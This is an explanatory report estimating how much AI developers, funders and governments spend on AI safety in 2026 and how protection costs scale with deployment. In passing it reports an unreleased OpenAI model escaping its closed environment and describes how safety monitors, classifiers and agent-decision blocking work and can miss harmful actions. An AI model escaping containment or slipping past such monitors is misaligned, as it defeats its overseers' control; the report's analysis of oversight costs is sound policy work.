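Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, alongside the 6 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni writes that the share of compute going to safety rose to 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself, and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports the same. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) states that AI-driven research for any purpose made up 12 percent of all R&D compute.

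Soni's reading is more likely to be right. Ghaffary reports that safety received 6 to 12 percent of computing resources "depending on the type of research being done", which makes sense only if both percentages are safety shares. The one point in favour of EconoTimes's reading is its report that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, since a company considering such a limit would have reason to publish how much those agents use.

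If Soni is right, agents were directing no more than half of Anthropic's R&D compute. Let *a* be the fraction of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. Agents' safety work then used 12*a* percent of the total. All safety work used 6 percent, so *a* is at most one half. If *a* was one quarter, agents' safety work used 3 percent of the total. The other 3 percent came from the remaining three quarters of the compute, where the safety share was only 4 percent. Large training runs might explain this lower share, since they use a great deal of compute and mostly serve capability.

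Someone who confused the two percentages and took 12 percent of Anthropic's entire compute bill for the half-year would get $1.07 billion, three times the estimate at the start of this section.

### Turning the share into dollars

The estimate itself takes one line:

0.06 × $5.93 billion ≈ $356 million.

If free access to Claude had cost nothing, R&D spending would have been $6.57 billion, including $394 million for safety. The true cost of free access lies somewhere in between, so uncertainty about it alone puts safety spending at $356 million to $394 million.

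The share and the bill don't match exactly, however. The share comes from one week in July, which is outside the six months covered by the bill, ending on June 30. The bill also includes internal use of Claude unrelated to AI research, such as drafting contracts. If that use accounted for 10 percent of the $5.93 billion, the safety estimate would fall to $320 million.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which includes the measured week. If R&D took 66 percent of that, as it did in the first half, and safety took 6 percent of the R&D share, safety research used close to $400 million of compute in three months, or about $30 million a week.

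Whether $356 million is keeping up with deployment depends on how deployment is measured. It equals about 2.2 cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and about 15 cents per dollar spent on serving paying customers. Anthropic hasn't given a safety share for 2025. If it was also 6 percent, safety would have used about $72 million of the R&D compute in the first half of that year, which Tom's Hardware puts at no less than $1.20 billion. That would have been 6.2 cents per dollar of revenue and 7 cents per dollar of serving cost. Safety compute would then have fallen by about two thirds relative to revenue and doubled relative to the cost of serving customers.

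A developer can also report the same safety spending as several different percentages. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a compute disclosure in which capability research uses 64 percent of compute, other research 4 percent, and classifiers that screen customers' requests 4 percent. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety research, safety accounts for 6 percent of research compute (4/68), 4 percent of all compute, or 8 percent of all compute with the classifiers included. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of R&D compute and comes to about 4 percent of its whole compute bill.

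### Salaries and security

The dollar estimate covers only compute, and salaries could add a lot to it. Outsiders have little information about salaries. Epoch AI divides the spending of three AI companies into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. It estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of projections made late that year.

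On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If we assume that each costs the company $1 million a year in pay and shares, the move represents at least $100 million of work a year. A count of compute would not include any of this work. A count that included staff would show a rise in safety spending, even though Anthropic's total costs would not rise, because these people already worked there.

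Security spending is even harder to find. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Claude is helping to write the replacement software, so some of this cost is compute and some is engineers' time. Little of this work looks like alignment, interpretability or evaluation research, so the $356 million probably excludes most of what Anthropic spends on protecting its models from theft.

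Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Using less compute for capability would raise the safety share even if safety researchers received no more chips. In a second version of their example, Larsen and Dean cut capability research to 19 percent of all compute and raise other research to 11 percent. The other research gets 2.75 times as much compute as before, but its share of research compute rises about sixfold, from 6 to 37 percent. Anyone comparing Anthropic's next disclosure with the first will need the amount of compute as well as the percentage.

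### OpenAI and other developers

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is an overhead rather than a share of a research budget. OpenAI uses about 20 units of compute to monitor every 100 units of work, so monitoring takes about one sixth of the combined total.

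OpenAI's 20 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, because OpenAI's figure covers running safeguards and Anthropic's covers mainly research. The cost of OpenAI's monitoring also depends on how much of its compute it monitors, with each $1 billion of monitored work adding what would be $200 million. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023.

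Safety spending that is an overhead on deployment can grow with it automatically, while a research budget grows only when somebody decides to increase it. For example, if OpenAI monitors all of some activity and the overhead stays at 20 percent, spending on monitoring doubles when the activity doubles.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved existing resources towards safety that month, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in. Like Anthropic's transfer of staff, such a move can increase safety work substantially without any new funding to announce, so the increase will not appear in counts based on announcements.

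Any total for frontier developers should also include Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but Anthropic's 6 percent is a poor basis for estimating what they spend. A developer with smaller training runs could report a higher share while doing less safety research. Google and Meta run large businesses besides AI, and the same security team may protect model weights, email and advertising systems, so someone would have to decide how much of that team's cost to assign to AI.

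### The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion

Only part of the largest recent one-year philanthropic plan is for anything resembling AI safety. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that it aimed to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas including AI resilience, life sciences and curing diseases, and civil society's use of AI.

AI resilience comes closest to safety and security spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, will lead this work, and that it deals with "new challenges that inevitably arise from more capable AI". That description could cover both research on controlling AI systems and help for people and institutions coping with AI's effects. Some resilience grants may therefore fall outside safety and security spending as well.

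The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* lists four areas of spending and describes life sciences as the most developed. An equal split of $1 billion would give AI resilience $250 million, but the foundation will probably not divide its first year's money equally when one area is further along than the others. The amount for safety will remain uncertain until the foundation publishes its grants by area.

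According to The Next Web, the $1 billion is an early instalment of the $25 billion that the Foundation committed when OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring in October 2025. Adding the two would count the same money twice.

The head of the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences programme previously ran a similar programme at Coefficient Giving, another large philanthropic funder, so Coefficient Giving's total giving also includes health research. A count should include only the funder's grants for AI safety and security, and spread each over the years it covers. A three-year grant of $6 million adds $2 million a year, even if the funder pays it all on the first day.

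### Nvidia's donated compute

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that the company will provide computer access worth $50 million a year for five years through British cloud companies. Recipients include the BOLD lab led by Oxford, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London. Part of the work is on robot safety.

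Donated compute is worth less to a laboratory than the same amount in cash, because the laboratory can't pay researchers with it. A laboratory that has people and ideas but too few chips will gain close to the full value, while one that needs engineers may leave some of its allocation unused.

The stated value also depends on the price Nvidia puts on an hour of chip time. $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year at an assumed $3 an hour, or about 2,900 at $2. If prices fall over the five years, a pledge fixed in dollars will buy more computation each year, while the dollar value of one fixed in chip-hours will drop. A count should record the chip-hours wherever the donor reports them.

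Even so, $50 million a year is a lot for university research on AI agents but very little compared with a frontier developer's budget. At the rate estimated for the third quarter, Anthropic's safety research uses $50 million worth of compute in less than two weeks.

### Governments and investors

Government spending on AI safety goes partly through specialised institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The right figure for each is what it spent in a financial year, which may differ from the budget its government announced. An institute that receives money for 50 posts and fills 30 hasn't yet spent the money for the other 20. A minister may also announce one sum for several years, or include money already announced.

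Institutes sometimes fund research as well as conduct it, so their money is easily counted more than once. The Alignment Project, a British research fund, combines government money with contributions from companies and charities. If a company reports its contribution, the institute reports the whole fund, and a university reports the grant it received, the same money is counted three times. Recording it only where the research takes place avoids this, and a separate list of funders can still show where it came from.

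The amount invested in AI security firms overstates how much protection it funds. A start-up that raises $60 million may take three years to spend it, and some of the money will go to sales staff and advertising. When a larger company buys the start-up, the purchase price goes to its previous shareholders and adds no protection by itself.

A firm's yearly costs are a better measure of spending than the money it raises. Suppose a firm raises $60 million in a funding round and spends $20 million that year, $5 million of it from customers and $15 million from investors. Counting the $20 million includes each source once. Adding the funding round to the customers' payments would give $65 million for a year in which the firm did $20 million worth of work. If the firm also sells security products unrelated to AI, the count should exclude what it spends on them.

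### The sums side by side

| Payer | Amount | Period | What it includes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $356 million | January to June 2026 | Compute for safety research, without salaries or most security work | Spent; estimate from Anthropic's share and Tom's Hardware's R&D figure |
| Anthropic | close to $400 million | July to September 2026 | The same, assuming the first-half split of compute | Spent; rougher estimate, using Josh You's total |
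| OpenAI | about 20 percent on top of monitored compute | From August 2026 | Safety monitoring | Running cost, reported by OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation | at least $1 billion | One year from March 2026 | AI resilience, life sciences and other areas | Promised |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Announced October 2025, no yearly amount | All its areas; contains the $1 billion | Promised |
| Nvidia | $250 million | Five years, $50 million a year | Donated compute for British research on agent safety | Promised |

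The rows don't add up to a total for the field. Coefficient Giving, the government institutes, AI security firms, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are missing, which doesn't mean they spend nothing. The two rows with dollar amounts already spent are both for one company's compute.

Totals that researchers compiled a few years ago can't fill the gaps. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Even if the share used for safety stayed the same, a field total from early 2025 would understate Anthropic's safety compute in early 2026 by a factor of about five. Extending an old total at a steady growth rate would be no more reliable, because payers' spending grows at different rates. Older totals may also have left out developers' own compute. If so, some of the growth in a newer total that includes it would come from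 better counting.

### Where the headline total goes wrong

Very little of the money announced in the table is yearly spending on AI safety. The table lists $25 billion and $1 billion from the OpenAI Foundation and $250 million from Nvidia, which add up to $26.25 billion, but the $1 billion is already part of the $25 billion, so the total promised is $25.25 billion. Only $1 billion of the Foundation's commitment has a one-year period, and Nvidia's pledge comes to $50 million a year, so the yearly total is $1.05 billion. The Foundation's $1 billion is for all of its areas together. If a quarter of it went to AI resilience and every resilience grant counted as safety, the yearly figure for safety, including Nvidia's pledge, would be $300 million, all of it still only promised and $50 million of it compute rather than cash.

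For developers, the choice that matters most is how to count work that serves both safety and capability. If 10 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026 advanced both equally, none of it would count as safety under the company's rule, and the estimate would stay at $356 million. Counting half of it would raise the safety share to 11 percent and the estimate to about $652 million. Counting all of it would raise them to 16 percent and about $949 million. A developer could thus report nearly three times as much safety spending by changing only how it counts this work.

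## Estimating how much protection a growing deployment needs

If customers used Claude eight times as much next year, Anthropic would have to screen about eight times as many requests, but it wouldn't need eight times as many people studying why models deceive. How much more protection is needed depends on which costs rise with use. Per-model costs are incurred once for each model, however many people use it. Per-use costs grow with activity. Threshold costs jump when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

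### Per-model costs

Testing before release is the clearest example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes automated tests of the model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, five evaluations of its hacking ability and an automated audit of its behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model's hacking ability on a cyber range, a network for practising attacks.

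Testing costs grow with the number of releases and with how new each model's abilities are. Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies when a model doesn't advance the frontier, including uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A developer that releases five minor upgrades a year could therefore spend less on testing than one that releases two models with unfamiliar abilities. The cost of alignment research is spread over even more models, since one training method can serve several generations. Fast deployment raises per-model costs mainly when competition pushes developers to release more often.

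### Threshold costs

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, CB-1, for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic isn't certain that Opus 5 crosses this threshold but treats it as though it does. The company therefore runs classifiers on requests in real time, controls who is exempt from them, pays outsiders to find weaknesses, prepares rapid responses to new ways around the safeguards, and protects the model's weights from theft.

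Much of this was already in place because Opus 5 has the same protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Most of the spending on defences comes when the first model crosses a threshold, and later models at the same level reuse those defences. A budget based on average spending over the past few years would not cover the next jump.

Protection can also become more expensive before a model reaches the next formal threshold. WHDH 7News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that safeguards on Anthropic's 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Anthropic is no longer sure that its current models couldn't help a sophisticated user, so it has restricted a wider range of biological research. It still judges that Opus 5 falls short of its next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

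Security costs can jump for the same reason. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". It gave three causes: its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its internal agents had outgrown the old methods of monitoring and access control, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Only the first creates a threshold cost. The other two grow with the company's operations, and Anthropic concluded that it could not hold security at a fixed capacity.

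### Per-use costs

Filters must examine every request, so their total cost rises with use, though a developer can lower the cost per request. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes a two-stage system for Opus 5's cyber safeguards. A probe, a cheap detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained to classify them.

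The saving can be large. If the probe costs 1 unit per conversation, and the classifier costs 50 but runs on only 2 percent of conversations, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units, compared with 50 for running the classifier on everything. These numbers are invented, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports a saving: the filtering system Anthropic introduced in early 2026 catches bad prompts more reliably and costs dramatically less to run. Savings like this come once per redesign, while use keeps growing between redesigns.

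Anthropic has also tried having Claude check its own conversations. After each response, the model writes a short assessment, hidden from the user, of whether the exchange might involve harm. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Claude Fable 5, this method found 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These percentages don't account for harmful conversations that both methods missed.

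The reported false-positive rate is 1 percent. If that means the method flags one in a hundred harmless conversations, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If another 100 conversations were harmful and the method caught 78 of them, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. False alarms increase with total use even if misuse doesn't, so a developer needs another automated stage before people review the flags.

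Some per-use costs now fall on customers. In November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a service that looks for harmful patterns across many requests, since each step of an attack may look harmless on its own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that customers keep the conversations in cloud storage they pay for, and that their own security teams investigate the alerts. If more of this work moves to customers, a developer's accounts will understate the growth of per-use costs.

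### How many reviewers agents would need

Anthropic blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, according to Soni. If a person spent ten minutes on each block, the work would take about 3,550 hours a month, or about 22 full-time reviewers working 160 hours each. The ten minutes is an assumption, because nobody has published the real figure or even whether people review every block. Eight times the activity, with the same share blocked, would require about 177 reviewers. Agent activity would grow eightfold in 9 to 17 months if it doubles every three to five and a half months, as the nearest available indicators suggest.

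The number of reviewers needed is proportional to the assumed time per block. August's total would take fewer than five people at two minutes a block and 133 at an hour a block. Even 177 reviewers would cost about $35 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each, which a developer of Anthropic's size could afford.

Automated review reduces the number of reviewers needed, but that number still grows with activity. If a model could correctly dismiss nine in ten blocks as harmless mistakes, people would review about 2,100 blocks in August. That would take two reviewers, or 18 at eight times the activity. The developer would also have to pay for the model's compute and for staff to check its judgements.

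Anthropic has relied on automated review for a job that people could not have done. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges in that time. At one minute each, reading them would have taken more than 1,100 people working full time for a year.

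Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Reviewing all 1,197 at ten minutes each would take one person about five weeks. But the filters had failed for 11 months before anyone reviewed the transcripts, and spending more on better filters would not have helped on platforms where they were switched off.

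Reviewers also have to sample allowed decisions, because reviewing blocks can't reveal dangerous actions that the screening let through. If they check *n* allowed decisions at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misses is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million checks, or 500,000 hours at ten minutes each. At that rate, a billion decisions a month could still contain up to 1,000 misses. To keep the limit at 1,000 misses a month with eight times the activity, reviewers would need to show a rate below one in eight million, which takes 24 million checks.

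Only software could check that many decisions, and it would have to fail in different ways from the screening software. Otherwise, it would overlook the same actions.

### Putting the costs together

A developer's yearly need for protection can be written as

C = nF + vD + K,

where *n* is the number of new models, *F* the cost of research and testing per model, *v* the cost of protecting one unit of use, *D* the amount of use, and *K* the cost of defences that a danger threshold requires.

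Suppose a developer spends $60 million on per-model work, $30 million on per-use protection and $10 million on threshold defences. If use grows eightfold, the total rises from $100 million to $310 million (60 + 240 + 10). Spending per unit of use falls by about 61 percent, but everyone is as well protected as before, provided the models are no more dangerous. If better filters halve the cost of protecting each use, $190 million is enough. If instead a new model crosses a threshold that doubles that cost and adds $40 million of defences, the total is $590 million.

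These amounts are invented, and no frontier developer publishes the actual split. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in the data on AI research done by AI. They write that existing data may not show whether people can keep overseeing this research as it accelerates, so they propose measures of both the automation and the oversight.

### Jones's argument from the value of life

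The formula gives the cost of keeping protection at its current level, which may be the wrong one. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) instead asks how much it would be worth paying to make human extinction less likely.

He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He then notes that US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

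Jones's model has one representative person, who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y.

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of life after the period, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending,

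u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this into

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L,

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent, and *L* is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. He puts *L* at about 180, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1 percent and η at only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

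For his full results, Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less than the last. The table gives his inputs and the optimal share of GDP to spend each year in his model. The share is 15.8 percent with every input at its baseline.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Recommended share when the input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% at a risk of 0.5%; 23.2% at 2% |
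| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% at 20%; 20.8% at 80% |
| Part of the removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% at 20%; 12.5% at 80% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% at 5 years; 10.2% at 20 years |
| Future people who count | none | none | 29.5% with as many as are alive today |

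More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, the recommended share falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The average share was 8.1 percent, and 65.1 percent of runs gave a share of at least 1 percent. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In that article, Jones says he can't name the exact figure but that it is far above current spending.

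### When spending is ineffective

In 33.1 percent of the main runs the best amount was zero. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Let *W* be what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, ξ the part of it that one year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* the number of years until the risk arrives. Spending nothing is best if

ξ × T × W < 1.

In the baseline, *W* is 60 percent of a year's GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If money is only a fifth as effective, the left side falls to 0.6 and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero if the risk is only 0.1 percent. People who think safety work achieves little therefore have a reason to spend nothing on it, even if they value survival highly.

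The recommended shares in the March 2025 version of the paper look too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. Removing the whole risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, and this spending removes two thirds of it, so people would pay about four times what they gained. The cause appears to be that the model uses two different units for income. An income of 1 means ten years' GDP in the calculation of how much risk the money removes, but one year's GDP in the calculation of what survival is worth.

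Measuring both in years divides the benefit by ten, which reduces the baseline recommendation to zero. With the other inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best level of spending is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though not all respondents were thinking of the next decade. The averages from the simulations would also fall. Jones was still quoting an average of about 8 percent to Gilson in January 2026.

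The correction makes the effectiveness of spending even more important. Jones assumes in the baseline that eliminating half of the removable risk takes a full year's GDP, more than $31 trillion. If a tenth of that sum were enough, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 2 percent of GDP a year, even at a risk of 1 percent.

### One third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their list of work to fund includes honesty and oversight, robustness in unfamiliar situations, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against AI-enabled attacks.

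Their main argument was that safety research was neglected. By their estimate, only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, while investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. They also argued that larger models would not solve safety problems automatically. They chose one third because they judged that safety should receive funding comparable to capability research, and did not derive it from an estimate of risk or of what the money would achieve.

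For Anthropic, a third of the estimated research compute for the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion, more than five times the estimate for safety research. At that rate, nearly 80 companies like Anthropic would together spend 1 percent of American GDP. The two proposals cover different spending, since Jones counts anything that lowers the risk, whoever pays for it.

Setting protection spending as a share of the research budget works well for per-model costs, because that budget grows as developers put more into new models. But use can grow faster than research, so the same share may not cover per-use costs.

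### If the risk is disputed

Developers' own reports don't establish how large the risk is. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Neither rating can be converted into a percentage for use in Jones's model. Anthropic defines this risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards don't prevent. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the definition but doesn't know how anyone would add up that harm. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk is low but questioned the method in Anthropic's report.

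Disagreement about the size of the risk is a serious problem for Jones's numbers, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. In his model, the benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 6 percent or zero should plan as if it were 3 percent. That is enough to justify some spending in the corrected baseline. For the same reason, although spending nothing is best in a third of the simulations, this doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that society should spend nothing. Each simulation treats its inputs as known, but a government has to choose a budget without knowing them.

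People can support the one-third proposal without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues argue that present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions, so someone sceptical of catastrophe could still support the proposal as a way to reduce present harms. But the proposed share is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten thousand, so a funder can't use the proposal to judge when a third is too much or too little.

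### If nobody knows what a dollar buys

Both proposals are weaker because no one has measured how much risk a dollar removes. Jones samples the effectiveness of spending from almost the whole range between useless and nearly perfect. Bengio and colleagues admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and claim only that more research may help.

A funder can still work out what a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Spending 1 percent of American GDP for ten years would cost about $3 trillion, or $8,500 per person. At $10 million a life, that pays for itself if it lowers everyone's chance of death by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.915 percent. Spending $1 billion costs each of roughly 340 million Americans about $3, and needs to lower that chance by only 3 in 10 million. A well-chosen billion seems much more likely to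 meet its target than $3 trillion does, so the case for spending more than today is stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

Developers could measure effectiveness most easily for filters and monitoring, by planting harmful requests in ordinary traffic and recording how many their systems catch at different levels of spending. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's self-assessments with a more expensive classifier is a step toward this kind of measurement. To turn the catch rate into risk removed per dollar, someone would still have to estimate how many of the missed requests would have led to serious harm.

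## Checking how quickly money can become protection

A developer that doubles its safety budget overnight won't double its safety work as quickly. How much money a field can use depends on the scarcest resource its work needs. For example, a laboratory with money for 20 projects, chips for 15 and enough experienced researchers to supervise 6 can run only 6 projects, even if it buys more chips.

Delay also reduces what the money buys, because use keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose a developer orders enough monitoring for today's use, the monitoring arrives L months later, and use doubles every T months. On arrival it covers a share of use equal to

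2^(−L/T).

If protection takes 12 months to arrive and the need for it doubles every 6 months, an order sized to the need when it is placed will cover a quarter of the need on arrival. To cover everything, the developer would have to order four times what it needs at the time. A research result that protects every user at once still covers everyone as use grows, though no one has that protection until the result arrives.

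### People

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical workforce had grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010, doubling roughly every 44 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 1.21).

These figures come from a list of 70 technical and 45 other organisations, with staff estimates based on their websites. The list leaves out people who do safety research at universities and companies without calling it that. For the policy and governance organisations, its compiler guessed what fraction of the staff work on AI safety and says some of the guesses may be too high. The list also includes Apart Research twice. It includes only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, but the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security in November 2026 alone.

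The growth rate may be too low. The list gives each organisation a single staff figure, so the curve for earlier years appears to use current staff numbers. A separate 2022 estimate put the technical workforce at about 300, which would mean that it doubled in three years, or grew by 26 percent a year. Even at that rate, an indicator of use that doubles every five and a half months would grow more than 90-fold while the workforce doubled once. There is little newer evidence. Founders started 24 safety organisations in 2024 and only 7 in 2025, but very young organisations are easy to miss.

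At 21 percent annual growth, the technical field gains a net total of about 130 people a year. Training programmes could admit far more people than that without speeding up growth, because trainees join the workforce only when someone hires them, and new researchers need supervision. MATS, a well-known training programme, has only 20 full-time posts on the list.

Gaining experience takes longer than training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with experienced people, who needed at least a year of technical safety work and a paper on a relevant problem to qualify. They had 2.5 years' experience on average. A funder who pays for a newcomer today should therefore expect to wait 12 to 30 months for an experienced researcher. A company can transfer its own engineers to safety work within weeks, but they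 too have to learn the field.

A shortage of people is visible when pay rises faster than headcount. If a laboratory's salary bill rises by 36 percent and pay per person rises by 30 percent, its staff has grown by only about 5 percent. If the new staff came from other safety groups, the total number of people in the field hasn't grown.

### Grants

Britain's Alignment Project, led by the country's AI Security Institute, shows how long public money takes to reach researchers. The government announced the fund in summer 2025. It awarded the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, on February 20, 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was six to nine months after the announcement.

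By then the fund had more than £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the first 60 projects received all of it, the average grant was about £450,000. The government planned to open a second round in summer 2026. If that round took as long as the first, its awards would come between about the start of 2027 and that spring.

An award also takes time to produce research. If a university takes four months to hire someone and that person needs a year to get a first result, money announced in summer 2025 yields its first findings in about June 2027, nearly two years later. Both durations are assumptions, but neither is unusually long for academic research.

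Funders can shorten the wait by taking applications year-round, or by keeping a list of projects they approved but couldn't afford in the last round. The Alignment Project also provides access to compute and mentoring from the institute's scientists, which helps researchers who need more than money. Mentoring is limited, though, because it takes scientists' time away from research.

A fund's decisions on proposals show whether it is short of money or people. A funder that rejects projects it considers good enough could use more money immediately. But if it has to lower its standards to spend its budget, it has reached the limit of what the field can absorb, and a larger fund would mostly pay for weaker projects.

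### Compute

Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so it mostly ordered the chips it runs in December 2026 between June and December 2025. Its revenue grew about twelvefold from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, so it had to order for a much larger business than it had at the time. Its continuing shortage of compute shows that it ordered too little.

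A safety team that needs new capacity faces the same wait. If use doubles every five and a half months, monitoring capacity sized for use on the day of the order covers 22 percent of use after 12 months and 10 percent after 18. A developer that wants to monitor everything in 2028 has to decide in 2026 or early 2027 how much capacity to set aside, before it knows how many customers or agents it will have.

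A developer can get capacity faster by moving chips from other work, which takes days but means giving up some sales or capability research. It can also rent capacity at short notice for a higher price. Some capacity is already under contract. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects the full supply from its SpaceXAI contract in December 2026 and the first chips from AMD in 2027, and it has further deals for Google's chips to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Setting aside part of these orders for safety would avoid the wait for a new purchase, but not the wait for delivery.

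Compute is the limiting factor when researchers have approved projects and unspent budgets but are waiting for chips. Plenty of safety research isn't limited this way. For example, each training run in the main experiments by Chen and colleagues took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. The 12 to 18 months matter most for monitoring, which grows with use, and for experiments on the largest models.

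### Tests

METR evaluates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR cannot reliably measure the newest models. If a model completed three of those five tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate on tasks that long would run from about 15 to 95 percent. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points on either side would require nearly 100 long tasks.

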